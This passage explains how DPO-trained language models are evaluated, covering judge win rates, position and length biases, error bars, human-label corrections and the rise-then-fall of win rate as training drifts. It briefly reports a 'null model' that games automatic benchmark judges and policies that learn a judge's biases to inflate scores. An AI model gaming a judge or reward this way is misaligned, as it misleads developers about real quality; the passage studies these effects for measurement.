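When the policy's answers are compared with the reference model's, the win rate directly measures the improvement from training. At step zero it should be 50 percent, up to random error, so it provides a test of the code, as does checking that the KL is zero. When the comparison answers come from a dataset, the win rate depends on who wrote them. A win rate of 61 percent against the summaries in a forum dataset is weak evidence about how the policy would do against a professional editor. Using a strong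 outside model as the opponent makes results easier to compare across studies, but small models then score near the bottom of the scale. The 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, for example, wins 2.6 percent of the time against GPT-4 Turbo. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) used both GPT-4 and the policy's own starting model as opponents.

The same improvement can look large or small depending on which model the policy is compared with. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds and training raises the policy's reward by 0.5. The win rate against the reference model goes from 50 to 62 percent. The win rate against an outside model whose reward is 3 higher than the reference model's goes from 4.7 to 7.6 percent. The random error is also smaller near 5 percent than near 50, but not by enough to make up for the smaller gain.

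Win rates against different opponents are sometimes consistent with each other. In the 2023 summarization experiment, GPT-4 preferred DPO to the human-written summaries about 61 percent of the time, and PPO (proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method) about 57 percent of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, DPO should then beat PPO about 54 percent of the time, and GPT-4 preferred DPO 54 percent of the time when it compared the two directly, although DPO's sampling temperature was slightly different. But *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which makes a ranking depend on the opponent. A developer who compares checkpoints should at least test them all against the same answers.

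### The human check in the 2023 paper

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments against those of human raters. To cover a range of quality, they took summaries from DPO, a supervised fine-tuned model and PPO at temperature 1. They paired each summary with one from PPO at temperature 0, which picks the most likely token at every step. About two dozen volunteers, mostly Stanford students with a technical background, compared 25 pairs each. Two people judged each pair containing a summary from DPO or PPO at temperature 1, and one person judged each pair containing a summary from the fine-tuned model. The researchers dropped ties, which made up about 1 percent of the human judgments.

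GPT-4 judged the summaries with two prompts. The question in the simple prompt was which summary better covered the most important points of the post. The concise prompt added that the summary should leave out unimportant details and that a good summary is "both precise and concise". The researchers tried the second prompt because, with the first, GPT-4 favored long and repetitive summaries more than people did. With both prompts, GPT-4 had to write a one-sentence comparison before its verdict, and the summaries appeared in random order.

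| | DPO | Fine-tuned model | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate according to people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Agreement of GPT-4 (simple) with people | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement of GPT-4 (concise) with people | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement among people | 65% | not measured | 87% |

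GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, and Rafailov and colleagues concluded that it was a reasonable substitute for human judges. But whether DPO beat PPO depended on the wording of GPT-4's prompt. The researchers used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were generally closer to the human ones.

Agreement on individual pairs is a poor guide to the accuracy of a win rate. In the DPO comparison, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often with the simple prompt, but the win rate from its judgments was 11 points too low, compared with 4 points with the concise prompt. Errors shift the win rate only to the extent that they favor one side, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Agreement can also be high because people strongly prefer one side. A judge that always voted against PPO at temperature 1 would have agreed with people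 83 percent of the time, only 2 or 3 points less than GPT-4 did. The DPO comparison was closer, so it is better evidence of how well GPT-4 can judge between similar policies.

GPT-4's error also differed between methods. With the concise prompt, GPT-4's judgments gave DPO a win rate 4 points lower than people's did, and the fine-tuned model one 11 points lower. The gap between the two models was therefore 22 points by GPT-4's judgments and 15 by people's. The human win rates have standard errors of roughly 3 to 4.5 points, so the 4-point difference could be chance. With either prompt, GPT-4 still ranked the three sets of summaries in the same order as people did.

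### Sampling error and neighboring checkpoints

Even a judge that always agreed with people would give a somewhat different win rate on a different set of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as a random draw from a much larger population. For $n$ verdicts of 0 or 1 and a true win rate of $p$, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. It is largest at 50 percent:

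| Prompts | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.1 points | ±6.1 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | ±4.4 points |
| 805 | 1.8 points | ±3.5 points |
| 2,048 | 1.1 points | ±2.2 points |

The first row covers the 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues, and the third covers AlpacaEval. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) used 500 responses to track the win rate during a DPO run.

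For a difference between two checkpoints, the errors of both count. If each checkpoint has its own 256 prompts, the standard error of the difference is 4.4 points, so a later checkpoint that scores 4 points higher may be no better at all. Using the same prompts for both helps, because some prompts are easy for both checkpoints and some are hard for both. Let $a$ be the share of prompts on which only the later checkpoint wins, and $b$ the share on which only the earlier one does. The difference in win rate is $a - b$, and its standard error is

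$$\sqrt{\frac{a + b - (a-b)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose the later checkpoint alone wins on 30 of 256 prompts, the earlier one alone wins on 20, and the verdicts match on the other 206. The difference is 3.9 points with a standard error of 2.8, which is much smaller than 4.4 but still too large to rule out chance. With 2,048 prompts and the same proportions, the standard error falls to 1.0 point and the improvement is clear.

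Some of the remaining noise comes from the answers, since each checkpoint could have written a different one. Sampling several answers per prompt and averaging their scores reduces it. For an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates the smallest difference that a comparison would detect 80 percent of the time. Under the paper's assumptions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers this difference from 12.9 points to 6.8. (The paper gives 13.2 and 7.5 because it uses 1/9 for a variance that should be 1/12 under those assumptions.) On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that pairing and averaging together reduced the standard error from 4 points to between 1 and 2. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since that changes the model's behavior and can increase the noise.

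The error calculation must use one average score per prompt, because ten answers to the same prompt are not independent observations. Mistakes in these calculations seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60 percent too small.

Picking the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate also biases that win rate upward. If ten checkpoints all have a true win rate of 50 percent and each is judged on its own 256 prompts, the highest measured win rate will be about 55 percent on average. Using the same prompts for all ten reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. Judging the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts gives a fair estimate of its win rate.

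### Errors that more prompts do not remove

Recent judges differ widely in position bias. In *BayesJudge* (2026), swapping the order of two summaries changed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's preference in 142 comparisons and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 908. In 794 of those 908, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found the same pattern for inconsistency in general. It tested thirteen judges, and their inconsistency scores rose by about 200 percent when the differences between answers became subtle.

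Judges also reward style, including elaborate formatting and length, and length bias has been studied the most. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found a strong preference for wordy answers in cheap models and none in frontier models. A developer therefore can't assume that a particular judge has or lacks a known bias.

Language model judges also favor related models. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that language models prefer their own answers, and that this may be part of a wider preference for text to which they assign a high probability. This bias need not change a ranking. When Dubois and colleagues compared five models using GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges, all three judges ranked the models in the same order. But the win rates varied considerably between judges. Mistral Large's win rate was 28 percent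 with Claude as the judge and 46 percent with itself as the judge.

A judge that does well on one benchmark may not suit another task. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked 21 judges on three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, which tests agreement with preferences, and nineteenth on JudgeBench, which tests whether the judge identifies the objectively correct answer.

LLM judges fail most severely when someone deliberately manipulates them. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that a "null model", which gives every instruction the same uninformative answer designed to fool the judge, could get top-ranked scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 and two other automatic benchmarks. Ordinary DPO training never uses the evaluation judge, so it can't directly search for such an answer, but the result shows that a high win rate doesn't prove the output is useful.

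### Correcting the judge with human labels

A small set of human verdicts can correct a judge's win rate. Let $h$ be the share of prompts on which people prefer the policy's answer. When they do, the judge agrees with probability $q_1$. When they prefer the comparison answer, it agrees with probability $q_0$. The judge's win rate $p$ and the human one are then related by

$$p = h\,q_1 + (1-h)(1-q_0), \qquad h = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

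*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates $q_0$ and $q_1$ from examples that both people and the judge labelled, then applies the second formula, which comes from a 1978 paper on screening tests. For a judge with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, a reported win rate of 60 percent corresponds to a human win rate of 50 percent.

The correction makes the win rate less precise, because dividing by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ magnifies every error in the estimates. Suppose people label 200 pairs to calibrate this judge and prefer the policy's answer in half of them. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives the corrected win rate a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, even if the judge labels an unlimited number of other prompts. The average of the 200 human verdicts alone has a smaller standard error, 3.5 points.

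PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts from that human average instead:

$$\hat h = \bar h_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}}).$$

The term in brackets is the win rate measured by the judge on all prompts minus the win rate it measures on the labelled ones, and the weight $\lambda$ is smaller for a worse judge. In the same example, the standard error is 2.8 points. If the judge agrees with people only 67 percent of the time, as GPT-4 did in the DPO comparison, and errs equally in both directions, the standard error rises to 3.3 points, barely lower than with the human labels alone.

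Both methods need care when a developer compares two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied judges that marked single answers as correct or incorrect, where the same formulas apply. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it was 12.7 points behind in the raw marks from one judge, Mistral Large. Correcting both models with the same estimates of $q_0$ and $q_1$ increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, because the judge's error rates were very different for the two models. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly showed Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends checking whether the judge's error rates are similar for both models before sharing labels between them. *DIAL* (2026) combines calibration to human preferences with a correction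 for position bias.

### Ranking models and ranking checkpoints

AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models had a correlation of 0.94 with that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers from anonymous models. This is good evidence that the judge can rank models whose quality differs a lot, but much weaker evidence that it can rank checkpoints of one run. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or detailed, its win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent. According to *MARO* (2026), Heineman and colleagues (2025) distinguish between a benchmark's ability to tell stronger models from weaker ones and its sensitivity to random variation between training checkpoints. A high correlation across models mainly reflects the first.

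A judge's bias is more likely to distort a comparison of checkpoints than a comparison of models. If two models are 20 points apart in quality, a 5-point bias does not change their order. Two neighboring checkpoints may be only 2 points apart, so a 5-point change in the judge's error can reverse their order. A bias that stayed constant across checkpoints would do little harm, but training can steadily strengthen the traits the judge overrates. The risk is greatest when the preference labels came from the same judge or a related one, because the policy then learns that judge's biases along with any real improvement.

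The judge's win rate can rise from 60 to 65 percent between two checkpoints that each have a human win rate of 50 percent. Let $q_1$ be the judge's rate of agreement with people when they prefer the checkpoint's answer, and $q_0$ its rate of agreement when they prefer the other answer. The false gain appears if $q_1$ stays at 0.9 while $q_0$ falls from 0.7 to 0.6 because the later checkpoint has learned a style that makes its weaker answers look good to the judge. Using the same prompts for both checkpoints reduces the random error, which makes the false gain look more convincing. Correcting both win rates with human labels from the early checkpoint raises the apparent gain from 5 to about 8 points.

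People would have to label answers from both checkpoints to reveal the change. If they preferred the comparison answer in 100 pairs per checkpoint, the estimated fall in $q_0$ would have a standard error of 6.7 points, so a true fall of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. With 400 such pairs per checkpoint, the standard error would be 3.4 points, but at a 50 percent win rate people would have to label about 800 pairs per checkpoint.

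## The 2024 summarization study of drift, win rate, accuracy and loss

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues measured KL divergence and win rate, as scored by a judge, at checkpoints from many training runs. They compared the win rate with each checkpoint's loss and implicit-reward accuracy to test directly whether the metrics logged during a DPO run predict the quality of the model's answers.

### The design

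The training data consisted of about 92,000 preference pairs from TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts and summaries. Each prompt was a post with its title and other metadata. The policies were models with 1, 2.8 or 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models made for research. After fine-tuning each model on the summarization data, the researchers trained it with the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss at seven values of β. Each run lasted one epoch, or a single pass through the pairs. With three model sizes, this made 63 configurations, and the budget allowed only one run of each.

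The researchers evaluated each run at its final checkpoint and at four evenly spaced intermediate checkpoints. They used the same 256 held-out prompts for every measurement. They sampled summaries of up to 512 tokens from the policy at temperature 1.0, and GPT-4 Turbo compared these with the dataset's summaries in random order.

### Win rate peaked early while drift kept growing

With all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. The final checkpoints showed this across values of β: beyond some point, runs that had drifted further had lower win rates. The same thing happened over time within single runs. At low β, most runs had their best win rate in the first quarter of the epoch, then got worse while the KL kept rising. (One caption in the paper links the decline in the smaller models to a "low KL budget", but the main text links it to wide budgets,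 so the caption probably means low β.)

These runs peaked within the first quarter of the epoch, so a developer who saved only the final checkpoint would have missed the best model. A quarter of the epoch is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 updates of 128 pairs each, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 updates. If the rate stayed constant afterwards, the updates up to the peak account for at most 16 percent of the learning rate summed over the whole run.

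The early peaks are hard to explain as noise. The standard error of a win rate on 256 prompts is about 3 points, so the best checkpoint of any one run is uncertain. But if all the checkpoints of a run were equally good, the first would have the highest win rate only about a fifth of the time, and most of the low-β runs peaked early, with several losses and model sizes.

A lower β generally led to a higher final KL. Kruzhilov found that a lower β led to a lower KL when β was very low, but he used plain gradient descent. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSProp, which rescales its steps much as AdamW does, and this rescaling cancels most of the effect Kruzhilov found.

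At the same β, IPO drifted less than DPO and SLiC and suffered less from overoptimization. Once the margin between the chosen and rejected answers passes 1, IPO reduces it, while DPO keeps increasing it. At a margin of 1, the slope of DPO's loss is still 54 percent of its initial value. SLiC stops increasing the margin at that point but doesn't reduce it, and it performed about as well as DPO. This suggests that IPO did better because it reduces margins above 1, rather than because it stops increasing them.

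At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further than the larger models, and its win rates were low and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization, and with IPO it showed little or none.

Gao and colleagues had fitted the curve $R(d) = d(a - b\log d)$ to reward-model scores, where $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The researchers found that this curve also described the win rates well, but noted that a quadratic in $d$ fits about as well.

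### Accuracy and loss did not predict the win rate

Researchers commonly judge a separate reward model by its accuracy, the share of preference pairs it ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between implicit-reward accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC, which suggests that accuracy is a poor way to choose a DPO checkpoint. For IPO, they found a weak positive correlation, but it came entirely from differences between model sizes and did not hold among checkpoints of the same size.

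The loss was no better as a predictor. The researchers point out that in pre-training and instruction tuning, by contrast, a lower loss tends to mean a better model. They measured both the loss and the accuracy on held-out pairs, so memorization of the training pairs can't explain the result.

The IPO correlation arose because larger models both fit the preference data better and write better summaries. An invented example with twelve checkpoints shows how this works. Each model size has two possible accuracies and two possible win rates, and each of the four combinations occurs once:

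| Model size | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 56% or 64% | 20% or 40% |
| 2.8B | 60% or 68% | 35% or 55% |
| 6.9B | 64% or 72% | 50% or 70% |

Within each size, accuracy carries no information about the win rate. The 6.9B checkpoints with 72 percent accuracy win 60 percent of the time on average, and so do those with 64 percent. Yet the correlation across all twelve checkpoints is 0.49. The covariance of accuracy $a$ and win rate $w$ splits into two parts:

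$$\mathrm{Cov}(a,w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}(a,w \mid \text{size})\right] + \mathrm{Cov}\left(\mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{size}],\, \mathbb{E}[w \mid \text{size}]\right).$$

The first part is zero here, and the second is 40 because average accuracy and average win rate both rise with model size. A line fitted to all the checkpoints would have a slope of 1.5 points of win rate per point of accuracy, but that slope doesn't help a developer who has already chosen a model size and only needs to pick a checkpoint.

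Larger models also did better with DPO, but there was no similar correlation, possibly because results varied more within each size. If the accuracies and win rates in the example varied twice as much around the same averages, the correlation would fall from 0.49 to 0.20. Since IPO was less prone to overoptimization, its win rates may have varied less within each size, which would make the differences between sizes easier to see.

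Measurement noise could also have hidden a real relation. Suppose that among checkpoints of one size, the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points and the true win rates one of 5. Measuring each on 256 prompts adds random errors of about 3 points. If those errors were independent, even a perfect correlation would appear as only about 0.48. The noise probably weakened the correlation less than this, because every checkpoint faced the same prompts and an unusually hard set would lower all the scores together. The study is therefore good evidence against a strong linear relation, but it could have missed a modest one.

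Accuracy and win rate can also be related even when their correlation is near zero. Suppose accuracy rises during a run from 60 to 62, 64, 66 and 68 percent, while the win rate goes from 46 to 52, 54, 52 and 46 percent. The correlation is exactly zero, although each accuracy corresponds to a single win rate. The relation still wouldn't help with picking a checkpoint, because accuracy alone doesn't show that the win rate peaks when accuracy is 64 percent.

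The loss depends on β as well as on the policy, and β differs even among checkpoints of one model size, so the same policy with the same win rate can have different losses. This may explain some of the missing correlation between loss and win rate. The accuracy result is more informative than the loss result because β does not affect which answer has the higher implicit reward.

### Win rate and the falling likelihood of chosen answers

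DPO often makes the chosen answers less likely, which looks alarming in a log. Rafailov and colleagues tested whether it harms the output by plotting the win rate against

$$\sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\right]},$$

computed on held-out pairs. The quantity under the root is the average log-ratio of the chosen answers with its sign flipped, and it approximates the forward KL if the reference model has learned the distribution of those answers. It grows as those answers become less likely.

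The plot looked much like the one for the ordinary KL. As the chosen answers lost probability, the win rate rose at first, then fell once the drop passed a certain threshold. The researchers conclude that falling likelihoods need not be a problem and are even necessary for improvement.

The "necessary" part follows largely from the definition, because as long as the approximation holds, the policy can't change at all unless the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls. An experiment was needed to show that the win rate rises early in this fall and drops later.

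A developer who sees the chosen log-probability falling can't tell from that alone whether the model is getting better or worse. The developer can find the threshold only by judging sampled answers, and it may differ for another model or dataset. To compare logged chosen rewards across runs with different β, the developer first has to divide each reward by its run's β.

### How far the findings extend

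The researchers had too little compute to test models larger than 6.9 billion parameters. Overoptimization was weaker at that size than at 1 billion, so the decline may be milder in larger models, but three sizes are too few to predict how much milder. The main experiments covered only one task, one dataset and one learning rate.

The study also included a brief check on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues (Anthropic-HH) using only DPO and SLiC. Plots of win rate against KL for different values of β showed the same overoptimization trend. The check did not cover accuracy and loss, so the finding about those measures comes only from the Pythia summarization runs.

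GPT-4 Turbo was the only judge, although the training labels came from people. As training continued, the policy might have learned human preferences that GPT-4 Turbo's judgments do not reflect, which would lower the win rate even if people liked the summaries more. Longer summaries could also have affected its judgments, and the study analyzed length separately.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) avoided this mismatch in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on TL;DR, but used the same trained reward model to label the preference pairs and judge the finished summaries. Each run lasted two epochs and was repeated with three random seeds. At β = 0.01, DPO reached its best win rate after 30 to 40 percent of the data, then declined as the KL rose. Because the labeller and judge were the same model, a difference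 between their preferences can't explain the decline. The peak came slightly later than in the 2024 study, though the model and the labels were different.

The same paper gives a reason to be wary of results from a single judge. On Anthropic-HH, Nguyen and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with a version that penalizes length. They used a reward model and GPT-4 to judge each method's answers against the chosen responses in the dataset. The length-penalized version's win rate was 2 points higher than ordinary DPO's under the reward model (84 percent versus 82) but 13 points lower under GPT-4 (58 percent versus 71).

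*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says that in direct alignment algorithms, performance commonly rises and then falls as KL increases. Where it peaks probably varies with the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) argues that for policies trained against a separate reward model, the KL at which true reward starts to fall must depend on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on. If something similar holds for DPO, "a quarter of an epoch" is specific to a dataset of 92,000 pairs and shouldn't be used as a general stopping rule.

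The learning rate can matter as much as β. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, varied both in DPO runs on two tasks. One was TL;DR summarization with Pythia 1B, which closely matches the smallest model in the 2024 study. The other was training Zephyr 7B to answer harmful prompts safely. They scored answers with a reward model and recorded the largest gain over the starting model within a fixed range of KL. These are the results with 128 pairs per update:

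| Task | β | Learning rate $10^{-7}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.203 | 0.198 |
| Summarization | 0.05 | 0.090 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| Summarization | 0.1 | 0.072 | 0.195 | 0.215 |
| Safety | 0.01 | 1.690 | 1.002 | 0.516 |
| Safety | 0.05 | 1.536 | 1.442 | 1.014 |
| Safety | 0.1 | 1.327 | 1.517 | 1.358 |

The middle column shows results at the learning rate that Rafailov and colleagues used. On summarization, the best gain at that rate hardly depended on β. Each entry is the highest gain a run reached, so a low β may do little harm if the developer stops training at that peak. On the safety task at β = 0.01, the best gain varied more than threefold with the learning rate. A study that uses a single learning rate can't show how much of the decline it measures comes from DPO and how much from that learning rate.

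Monteiro Paes and colleagues also calculated the largest reward gain that any policy could achieve at each KL, using 10,000 samples per prompt from the starting model. For Pythia 1B, the limit within the range was 0.387. The best DPO run reached 0.218, and best-of-n sampling with very large $n$ reached 0.385. The small model's weak results therefore aren't due only to a lack of summaries within reach that this reward model scores highly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO, because the limit assumes direct access to the reward model's scores, while DPO uses only preference labels.

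These two later sweeps did not test whether accuracy or loss predicts the quality of sampled answers. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model that had two stages of DPO before reinforcement learning, and whose training metrics and output improved together. The loss fell, and the accuracy and margin rose. On held-out tasks, the final checkpoint also earned a higher reward than the starting model, both with one answer per prompt and with several. But this compares only the beginning and end of training. The last checkpoint can still be better than the first when the win rate peaks early and then declines, so the result doesn't show whether a checkpoint with higher accuracy is a better choice than an earlier one.

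## When longer answers raise the win rate

A model's win rate with a judge can rise because its answers have become longer, even if they are no better. To examine this, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) tracked length, win rate and KL divergence together in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on two sets of human preference data, the Anthropic-HH dialogues and the TL;DR summaries, with β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. The trained models answered 256 held-out prompts, and GPT-4 compared each answer with the dataset's preferred one.

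### How a small gap in the data doubles the length

People preferred slightly longer answers in both datasets:

| Dataset | Mean length, preferred | Mean length, rejected | Standard deviation, preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 79.6 tokens | 75.7 tokens | 74.0 tokens |
| TL;DR | 37.9 tokens | 35.2 tokens | 13.9 tokens |

The gap is only 5 percent for dialogue and 8 percent for summaries, but the DPO models' answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data. Lower values of β led to longer answers.

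Part of this growth follows from the objective itself. Suppose the reference model wrote both answers in each pair, the Bradley-Terry model holds and the rewards differ little. Writing $|y|$ for the length of an answer in tokens, the gap in the data and the lengthening by the ideal policy $\pi^*$ are then roughly

$$\mathbb{E}\left[|y_w| - |y_l|\right] \approx \mathrm{Cov}(|y|, r), \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[|y|\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[|y|\right] \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(|y|, r).$$

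The policy's answers should therefore grow by the gap divided by β. At β = 0.1, dialogue answers would grow by 39 tokens, about half the increase needed to double their length, and summaries would grow by 27 tokens, about three quarters of the increase needed to double theirs. At β = 0.5, the increases would be only 8 and 5 tokens. The growth is the same whether people liked length itself or something that comes with it, such as detail.

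The loss itself may also favor longer answers. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a long chosen answer can produce a larger margin than a short one of the same quality. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on pairs in which the chosen answer was always the shorter one. Its average score on five benchmarks was 40.6, against 51.0 after training on pairs in which the chosen answer was always longer. When they counted the same number of tokens from both answers, the score from training on shorter chosen answers rose to 49.7. Length clearly affected training here, although a model trained only on short chosen answers may simply learn to be too brief.

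Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, use the gradient to show that the loss is more sensitive to the probability of whichever answer is less likely, usually the longer one. But the loss has equal and opposite slopes with respect to the two answers' log-probabilities, so this argument alone doesn't show that training favors long answers.

### The dialogue run, checkpoint by checkpoint

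Park and colleagues also trained models with a penalty on length. They subtracted α for each token from the reward in the RLHF objective, which changes the margin in the DPO loss to

$$m + \alpha\left(|y_w| - |y_l|\right).$$

A pair with a longer chosen answer starts with a positive margin, so the policy learns less from it. With α = 0.01, the first update from a pair shrinks by about a quarter if the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, and grows by about a quarter if it is 50 tokens shorter.

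With the penalty, average lengths stayed much closer to the reference model's but were still slightly higher. The approximation for the ideal policy predicts much shorter answers at these values of α. Either training stops well short of the ideal policy, or something besides the gap in the labels increases length.

The most detailed comparison is between two dialogue runs at β = 0.1, one standard and one penalized, each lasting two epochs. The researchers measured every checkpoint on the same prompts. The paper gives α as 0.1 for the penalized run but at most 0.01 for its main dialogue experiments, so one of the figures may be a typo.

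In the standard run, answers became almost twice as long as the reference model's within the first tenth of an epoch, and the win rate peaked at that point. Length and KL kept rising for the rest of the two epochs, but the win rate did not improve again.

In the penalized run, answers grew little, KL rose slowly and the win rate improved steadily. Its final checkpoint had a higher win rate than the standard run's, with less than 40 percent of the KL and answers about half as long.

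Anthropic-HH has about 161,000 pairs, so a tenth of an epoch is about 126 updates at the paper's batch size of 128. The learning rate would still have been in its 150-step warm-up. If it stayed constant after the warm-up, those first 126 updates account for about 2 percent of the learning rate summed over both epochs.

An example from the paper shows what the extra length can look like. A user considering renting a moving van asks whether anyone can drive one. The reference model's answer is "No." The standard DPO model's answer is to buy a driver's manual on Amazon, followed by a remark about plastic packaging. The penalized model's answer is that the renter needs a license and two and a half years of driving experience. GPT-4 rated only the penalized model's answer above the dataset's, although the two-and-a-half-year requirement appears to be made up.

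### Whether the judge explains the early peak

The 2023 DPO paper reported that DPO reaches its best dialogue performance within a few hundred updates. Park and colleagues think this happens because the policy quickly learns to write longer answers, which GPT-4 is biased toward as a judge, but fails to learn subtler features of good answers. The penalty removes the gain from writing more, so the policy goes on to learn those features.

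Some evidence suggests that the judge favored longer answers. For summaries, Park and colleagues used the simple prompt from the 2023 paper. With that prompt, GPT-4 had favored long and repetitive summaries more than people did. They also cite a correlation of 0.96 between models' win rates and the number of unique tokens in their answers. That figure is weaker evidence, because better models may write longer answers for good reasons. Park and colleagues did not measure GPT-4's length bias on their own dialogue answers.

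A simple preference for length can't explain the whole curve, because length kept rising after the win rate peaked. Either GPT-4's preference for length levels off, or the answers got worse in some other way. In the second case, the win rate would hide the decline. Suppose the log-odds of winning equal the answer's quality plus 0.6 for every doubling of length. A checkpoint with a quality of 0.1 and doubled length wins 67 percent of the time. A later one with a quality of −0.1 and 2.4 times the original length wins 66 percent of the time. At the original length, they would win 52 and 48 percent of the time.

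GPT-4's judgments also depended on more than length. Penalized runs at lower β produced answers of the same average length as standard runs at β = 0.5, but their win rates were higher by close to 20 percent on dialogue and 15 percent on summaries. If GPT-4 favored long answers, its judgments would also have understated the penalized run's lead over the standard run in the two-epoch comparison.

Results from Lu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's response to length depends on the task. They trained Pythia 2.8B with nine methods, and GPT-4 compared the answers with those of the fine-tuned starting model. Five of the nine were:

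| Method | Dialogue: win rate | Dialogue: tokens | Summaries: win rate | Summaries: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74% | 250 | 61% | 54 |
| DPO with Park's length penalty | 69% | 246 | 58% | 47 |
| DPO plus fine-tuning on chosen answers | 86% | 41 | 46% | 41 |
| SimPO, which averages over tokens | 79% | 15 | 33% | 32 |
| SamPO, which counts equally many tokens | 83% | 113 | 66% | 70 |

Across all nine methods, the correlation between length and win rate is −0.77 for dialogue and 0.82 for summaries. The methods differ in more than length, so neither number measures the judge's bias. Still, the dialogue results are evidence against a strong general preference for long answers. Some of the SimPO model's answers were as short as "Sure!", and Lu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 chose them because it had to pick a winner.

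The penalty may not work reliably. In the same table, it barely shortened the answers on dialogue and came with a lower win rate than standard DPO. (The table gives exactly the same length for another method, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.) Liu and colleagues had better results with the penalty on newer models. Answers became 5 to 34 percent shorter in all six of their settings, and the length-corrected win rate rose in four and fell in two.

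Slower training is another possible explanation for the penalized run's steady improvement. That run ended at less than 40 percent of the standard run's KL, so it may not have reached the point where the win rate starts to fall. Park and colleagues claim a higher win rate only over the standard run's final checkpoint, which came long after that run's win rate had peaked. A fairer comparison would use the standard run's best checkpoint, or its win rate at the same KL.

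Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tested the penalty over a wider range of KL, using the 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries. The penalty changed the relation between KL and win rate, but the win rate still fell at high KL, and they thought the penalty might even make overoptimization worse. In part of the range, the penalized model had a lower win rate than the standard one. Length therefore can't be the only cause of the decline, at least on summaries. It remains a plausible explanation for much of the quick early gain on dialogue.

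A direct test would be to give the saved answers to judges with different length preferences. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its judge models favored longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored concise ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that several recent reward models penalize length, sometimes so strongly that they prefer a concise wrong answer to a correct one. If the early peak disappeared with a judge that had no length preference, Park and colleagues' explanation would be much stronger.

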